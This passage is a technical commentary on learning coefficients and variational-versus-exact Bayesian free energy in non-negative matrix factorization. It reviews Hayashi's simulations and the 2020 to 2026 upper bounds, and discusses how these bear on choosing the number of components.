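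A correct formula for λ_vb would remove this reversal but not all of the distortion, because the correction replaces λ with an upper bound that is tighter for some models than for others. With both shape parameters at 1, the bound is exact for H = 1 and too high by ½ for H = 2. The corrected score would penalize the larger model by an extra ½ log n, about 3.5 nats at n = 1,000. Model comparison depends on the differences between free energies, which a bound on each gap does not determine.

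### Guarantees on prediction

The bound on λ also limits the prediction error of exact Bayesian inference, whatever the value of λ_vb. To leading order, the expected divergence from the true distribution to the predictive one is at most the bound divided by n. In the 4-by-4 example with shape parameters of 0.25, this limit is 4/n, half the 8/n of a regular model with 16 parameters. About 4,000 matrices would be enough to reduce the expected divergence to 0.001 nats. An analyst who knows only that H0 is 1 or 2 can use the larger of the two limits, 7/n, and plan for 7,000 matrices.

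Hayashi argues that Gibbs sampling is more reliable than variational inference because the theory covers the sampler's prediction error as well as its free energy. This guarantee requires that the sampler has converged and that the model contains the true distribution. It does not extend to variational inference, whose prediction error is not λ_vb/n. Hayashi points to linear neural networks, which are equivalent to matrix factorization without the sign constraint. Researchers have derived the variational coefficients for both free energy and prediction error in these networks, and the two differ.

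A large gap also doesn't imply poor predictions. In the one-component case, the variational posterior misses most of the ridge, but every point on the rescaling curve gives the same product UV and so the same distribution for the next matrix. The ½ log n term therefore measures lost information about the scale of the factors, which doesn't affect the model's predictions.

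## Testing and sharpening the bound, 2020 to 2026

A simulation in the 2020 paper tests the upper bound on λ. Hayashi's estimates all lie below the bound, but at two of the four prior settings they also lie below the true λ, which weakens the test. Hayashi lowered the bound in the 2021 thesis, and again with two colleagues in September 2026. With three or more true components, the newest bound makes the guaranteed approximation gap much larger.

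### The simulation

The simulated model has 4-by-4 matrices, H = 2, H0 = 1 and both rate parameters equal to 1. For each of four prior settings, Hayashi generated 20 data sets with n = 500 and 20 with n = 1,000, and ran Cemgil's Gibbs sampler on each. Hayashi discarded the first 20,000 draws and kept every twentieth after that, for a total of 1,000 draws when n = 500 and 2,000 when n = 1,000.

The prediction error G_n has mean λ/n to leading order, but it varies a lot between data sets. Hayashi therefore combined it with W_n, Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, which estimates prediction loss from the training data alone. W_n is the average of minus the log predictive probability of the observed matrices, plus a penalty that grows with the posterior variance of the log-likelihood. When G_n is too high by chance, W_n − S_n is too low by about the same amount, so their sum is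 stable:

G_n + W_n − S_n = 2λ/n + o_p(1/n)

Multiplying the left side by n/2 and averaging over the 20 data sets gives the estimate of λ.

| Both shape parameters | λ_vb by formula | Upper bound on λ | Estimate, n = 500 | Estimate, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 3.74 ± 0.04 | 3.73 ± 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4.5 | 4.05 ± 0.07 | 4.15 ± 0.08 |
| 1 | 8 | 5.5 | 4.52 ± 0.05 | 4.54 ± 0.06 |
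| 2 | 8 | 7.5 | 4.76 ± 0.05 | 4.79 ± 0.05 |

Hayashi took the λ_vb values from Kohjima and Watanabe's formula, which Hayashi regarded as already confirmed by their experiment, and did not run variational inference in this simulation. The simulation therefore could not show that the formula's values are too high in the first two rows, where the trial distribution for surplus components gives lower values of 5 and 6.

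### Estimates below the true value

For shape parameters of 1 or more, λ in this model is exactly 5, the unconstrained value λ_MF, so all four estimates at shapes 1 and 2 are too low. Hayashi does not make this comparison.

Part of the shortfall has a known cause. In the thesis, Hayashi gives the next term of the expected prediction error:

E[G_n] = λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n) + o(1/(n log n))

If m is 2, the estimate should fall short of λ by about 1/log n, which is 0.145 at n = 1,000.

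The value of m comes from fits that split the true component in two, with both columns proportional to the true column and both rows proportional to the true row. In the local coordinates of the 2026 paper, described below, the squared error near such a fit behaves like a sum of seven squares plus ‖x‖²‖y‖², where x and y have three entries each. The squares contribute 7/2 to λ. The zeta function of the product is proportional to 1/(2z + 3)², which has a pole at z = −3/2, so the product contributes 3/2. The total is again λ = 5, and m = 2 because the pole is double.

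The correction lowers the expected estimate to about 4.86, which explains most of the shortfall at shape 2 but only a third of it at shape 1. The rest could come from smaller terms in the expansion or from a sampler that had not fully explored the posterior. More data would help only slowly, because halving 1/log n requires increasing the number of matrices from a thousand to a million.

At shapes 0.25 and 0.5, λ probably equals the upper bound. The surplus component can either vanish, which gives a local coefficient of 3.5 + 2φ when both shape parameters equal φ, or share the true component, which gives 5. A rough scaling calculation puts intermediate cases between these two values, so λ should be the smaller of the two, which is 4 at shape 0.25 and 4.5 at shape 0.5. The estimates fall short of these values by 0.27 and 0.35, similar to the errors at the other settings. If λ does equal the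 bound, the estimate of 3.73 at shape 0.25 is also too low, and the gap there grows no faster than log n.

Hayashi also conjectured from the table that λ keeps growing with the shape parameters, since the estimate rises between shapes 1 and 2. But λ is 5 at both shapes, so the rise is an effect of the finite sample. At shape 2 the theorem guarantees a gap of only 0.5 log n, while the actual coefficient of log n is 3 if the formula's λ_vb of 8 is correct at that shape.

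Hayashi also concludes that learning is unstable near Kohjima and Watanabe's critical line, because the estimates vary most at shape 0.5, which lies on it, and advises against choosing shape parameters near the line. The evidence is weak. A spread computed from 20 runs is uncertain by about 16%, and the critical line applies to variational inference, whereas the estimates come from a Gibbs sampler. All four settings also lie on φ_U = φ_V, the critical line that Hayashi proposed for Bayesian inference, so the experiment has no settings off that line for comparison.

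### The 2021 bound

The 2020 bound treats each true component separately. Hayashi and Watanabe had already found a tighter bound by treating them in pairs, but only for positive bounded priors. In the thesis, Hayashi extends it to gamma priors:

λ ≤ [(H − H0) min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V) + H0(M + N − 2) + δ] / 2

As before, δ is 1 if H0 is odd and 0 if it is even. In an appendix on the thesis defence, Hayashi explains that the 2020 paper gave the looser bound because the exact value for two components was not yet proved for general shape parameters. An upper bound needs only one strictly positive exact fit, and near such a fit the shape parameters do not matter.

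Hayashi also states that the bound is exact when H = H0 = 2. That part of the proof uses λ_MF as a lower bound, which requires a bounded prior, and the prior is bounded only if its shape parameters are at least 1. With sparser priors, an exact factorization that contains zeros can make λ smaller.

Subtracting the new bound from λ_vb raises the true components' contribution to the gap from H0/2 to H0 − δ/2. (The thesis states this correctly in its theorem, but the proof has the wrong sign on δ.)

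At the defence, Hayashi said that the prior does not have to be a gamma distribution, since any prior with the same power of the parameter near zero gives the same bound, provided its other factors are positive and bounded. Hayashi also said that the theory currently cannot handle matrices that grow in proportion to n, and recommended sampling for analysts who want the actual posterior and variational inference for those who care more about speed.

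### The 2026 bound

Hayashi and colleagues no longer split up the true components. For gamma priors, their bound is

λ ≤ [(H − H0) min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V) + H0(M + N − H0)] / 2

This equals the 2021 bound for one or two true components and is lower for three or more, by 2 with three components and by 8 with five. The surplus components contribute the same amount as before.

The proof starts with H = H0 and an exact factorization U0V0 whose entries are all strictly positive. Small changes in any direction keep the entries positive, so the sign constraint has no effect nearby. With U = U0 + ΔU and V = V0 + ΔV, the error is

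UV − U0V0 = ΔU·V0 + U0·ΔV + ΔU·ΔV

Let a and b be the ranks of U0 and V0. After a change of basis for the rows and columns, the two linear terms can produce any values in the error matrix except in a block of M − a rows and N − b columns. The number of cells outside the block is

R = MN − (M − a)(N − b)

The errors in those R cells can therefore serve as local coordinates, written z. When they are all zero, the remaining block is a product XY, where X has c = H0 − a − b + r columns and Y has c rows. The entries of X and Y are also independent coordinates, and they can be negative. The squared error then has the same λ as

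‖z‖² + ‖XY‖²

The first term contributes R/2. The second term is an unconstrained matrix factorization whose true matrix is zero, so Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula gives its contribution. Hayashi and colleagues check every case of that formula and find that the total never exceeds H0(M + N − H0)/2.

If H0 = r, both factors of every exact fit have rank H0, so c is zero, the product disappears, and R is H0(M + N − H0). For a positive bounded prior, λ is then exactly H0(M + N − H0)/2. With 5-by-5 matrices and five components, the bound falls from 20.5 to 12.5, the unconstrained value.

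Hayashi and colleagues used OpenAI's ChatGPT to explore lines of argument for some of the proofs, and reviewed the results themselves.

### What remains of the 2017 conjecture

Hayashi and Watanabe had conjectured that λ equals λ_MF when H0 = r and is strictly larger when H0 > r. Hayashi and colleagues prove the equality for H = H0 and show that the strict inequality does not hold in general.

A counterexample is the matrix with rows 1100, 1010, 0101 and 0011, with a small positive constant added to every cell. The constant leaves the ordinary rank at 3 and the non-negative rank at 4, but allows a strictly positive factorization. For H = 4 and a positive bounded prior, λ and λ_MF are both 8. More generally, for square matrices with H = H0 > r, the two coefficients are equal exactly when, at the exact fit with the smallest local coefficient, neither factor's rank exceeds r by more than (H0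 − r)/2, rounded up.

Hayashi and colleagues leave the exact value for H > H0 to future work. A small extension of their argument gives this value for positive bounded priors when H0 = r and r is at least 1. For example, if the truth is u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 and the model has three components, the third can have column u_1 + u_2 and row η(v_1 + v_2), with η(v_1 + v_2) subtracted from each of the other two rows. The product is unchanged, and every entry stays positive for small enough η.

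Both factors of this fit have rank 2, the same as the true matrix. The local coordinates also work here, with H in place of H0, and give a coefficient of λ_MF. Since λ_MF is also a lower bound, λ = λ_MF. The same construction works for any number of true and surplus components, so the first half of the conjecture holds for all H ≥ H0 whenever the true matrix has a strictly positive factorization. With 4-by-4 matrices, H = 3 and H0 = r = 2, λ is 7, while the 2026 bound gives 8.

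### Three true components

The effect on the approximation gap is clearest when the model has no surplus components. For example, for 4-by-4 matrices with H = H0 = r = 3, λ_vb is 12.

| Bound | Upper bound on λ | Guaranteed coefficient of log n in the gap | Leading term at n = 1,000, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 10.4 |
| 2021 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 17.3 |
| 2026 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 31.1 |

When both shape parameters are at least 1, the last row is exact. λ_MF is also 7.5, and neither earlier objection to the λ_vb formula applies, because there are no surplus components and zeros in the factors would only raise the variational free energy. For shape parameters between ½ and 1, 4.5 is still a valid lower bound.

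In general, when H = H0, the guaranteed coefficient of log n is now H0²/2. Multiplying U by an invertible H0-by-H0 matrix and V by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, and such a matrix has H0² free entries. The posterior therefore has H0² directions in which it does not narrow as n grows, and each adds ½ log n to the approximation error of a product distribution. The 2020 bound counted only the H0 directions that rescale a single component.

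Hayashi and colleagues note that combining their bound with Kohjima's λ_vb immediately gives a tighter bound on the gap. With surplus components, that combination inherits the error in λ_vb. If the trial distribution is the best one available and min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V) is below (M + N)/2, the guaranteed coefficient is instead

[(H − H0) min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V) + H0²] / 2

### Mean field in other coordinates

Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020) proved in *Evidence bounds in singular models* that mean-field inference gives the correct λ log n term for any singular model in normal form, which seems to contradict all of the above. In normal form, K is a product of even powers of the coordinates, and the prior is a product of powers of the coordinates times a positive function. They simplified the analysis by replacing the random log-likelihood ratio with its expected value.

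For example, let K(a, b) = a²b² on the unit square, with a uniform prior. Suppose b stays uniform and a follows a normal curve of width n^(−1/2), cut off at zero. The misfit, n times the average of a²b², stays bounded. The distribution of a has a divergence of ½ log n from its prior, up to a constant. Since λ is ½, this product distribution achieves λ log n. The exact free energy is lower by log log n because m is 2. In general, Bhattacharya and colleagues bound the mean-field error by (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. They also show, by studying the standard update algorithm in two dimensions, that the order of their bound cannot be improved.

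The two results are compatible because independence depends on the choice of coordinates. The smallest possible NMF model has a single count with mean uv and a true mean of t. Here λ is ½ and λ_vb is 1, so a distribution that makes u and v independent has a gap of ½ log n. In the coordinates z = uv − t and s = log(u/v), K behaves like z² and does not depend on s. On a bounded region, a product distribution that is narrow in z and wide in s achieves ½ log n, matching λ, so the gap stays bounded. Changing coordinates does not alter the divergence between two distributions, but it changes which distributions count as products. In u and v, this distribution follows the curved ridge that Cemgil's approximation misses.

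Normal form is still not a practical remedy for NMF. Hironaka's theorem from algebraic geometry guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but they may differ between regions of parameter space, and they depend on K and therefore on the unknown truth. The single count is an exception, since an analyst can use uv and u/v without knowing t. Cemgil's fast updates also depend on gamma priors for the original entries of U and V.

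### Choosing the number of components

Analysts often use the variational free energy to choose a model, so the gap matters most if it changes their choice. In *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation*, Zhang and Yang (2023) call it an open problem whether this method is consistent, meaning that it picks the right model with probability approaching one. They show that it tends to choose the same model as the Bayesian information criterion, which is known to be consistent. Their argument relies on the variational distribution approaching a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate, so it does not cover NMF, where that estimate is not unique.

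The normal case shows what changes. If the posterior is normal with precision matrix Θ (the inverse of its covariance), the best product distribution keeps only the diagonal of Θ, and the gap is

½ log ( Π_i Θ_ii / det Θ )

In a regular model, every entry of Θ grows like n, so n cancels and the gap stays bounded. In the single-count example, the posterior does not narrow in one direction, so locally the determinant grows only like n, while the product of the two diagonal entries grows like n². This again gives a gap of ½ log n.

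Zhang and Yang also separate the error due to hidden variables from the error due to treating parameters as independent. In NMF with H = H0, the hidden counts add only a bounded amount. The variational distribution of U and V has a width of about n^(−1/2), so using one fixed set of splitting probabilities adds an error of about 1/n per count. The number of counts is proportional to n, so the total stays bounded. The growth of (H0²/2) log n therefore comes from treating U and V as independent.

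An unbounded gap does not by itself lead to the wrong choice. In the 4-by-4 example with H0 = 1, moving from one component to two raises the leading penalty if the trial distribution is optimal and λ equals its upper bound at shape 0.25.

| Both shape parameters | Exact Bayesian | Variational | Bayesian information criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 log n | 1 log n | 4 log n |
| 1 | 1.5 log n | 4 log n | 4 log n |

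All the penalties are positive, so with enough data each method would reject the surplus component. The methods differ in how readily they accept a real but weak component. With shape parameters of 1 and n = 1,000, such a component would have to improve the fit by roughly 28 nats to be accepted under the variational criterion, but only about 10 under exact Bayesian inference.
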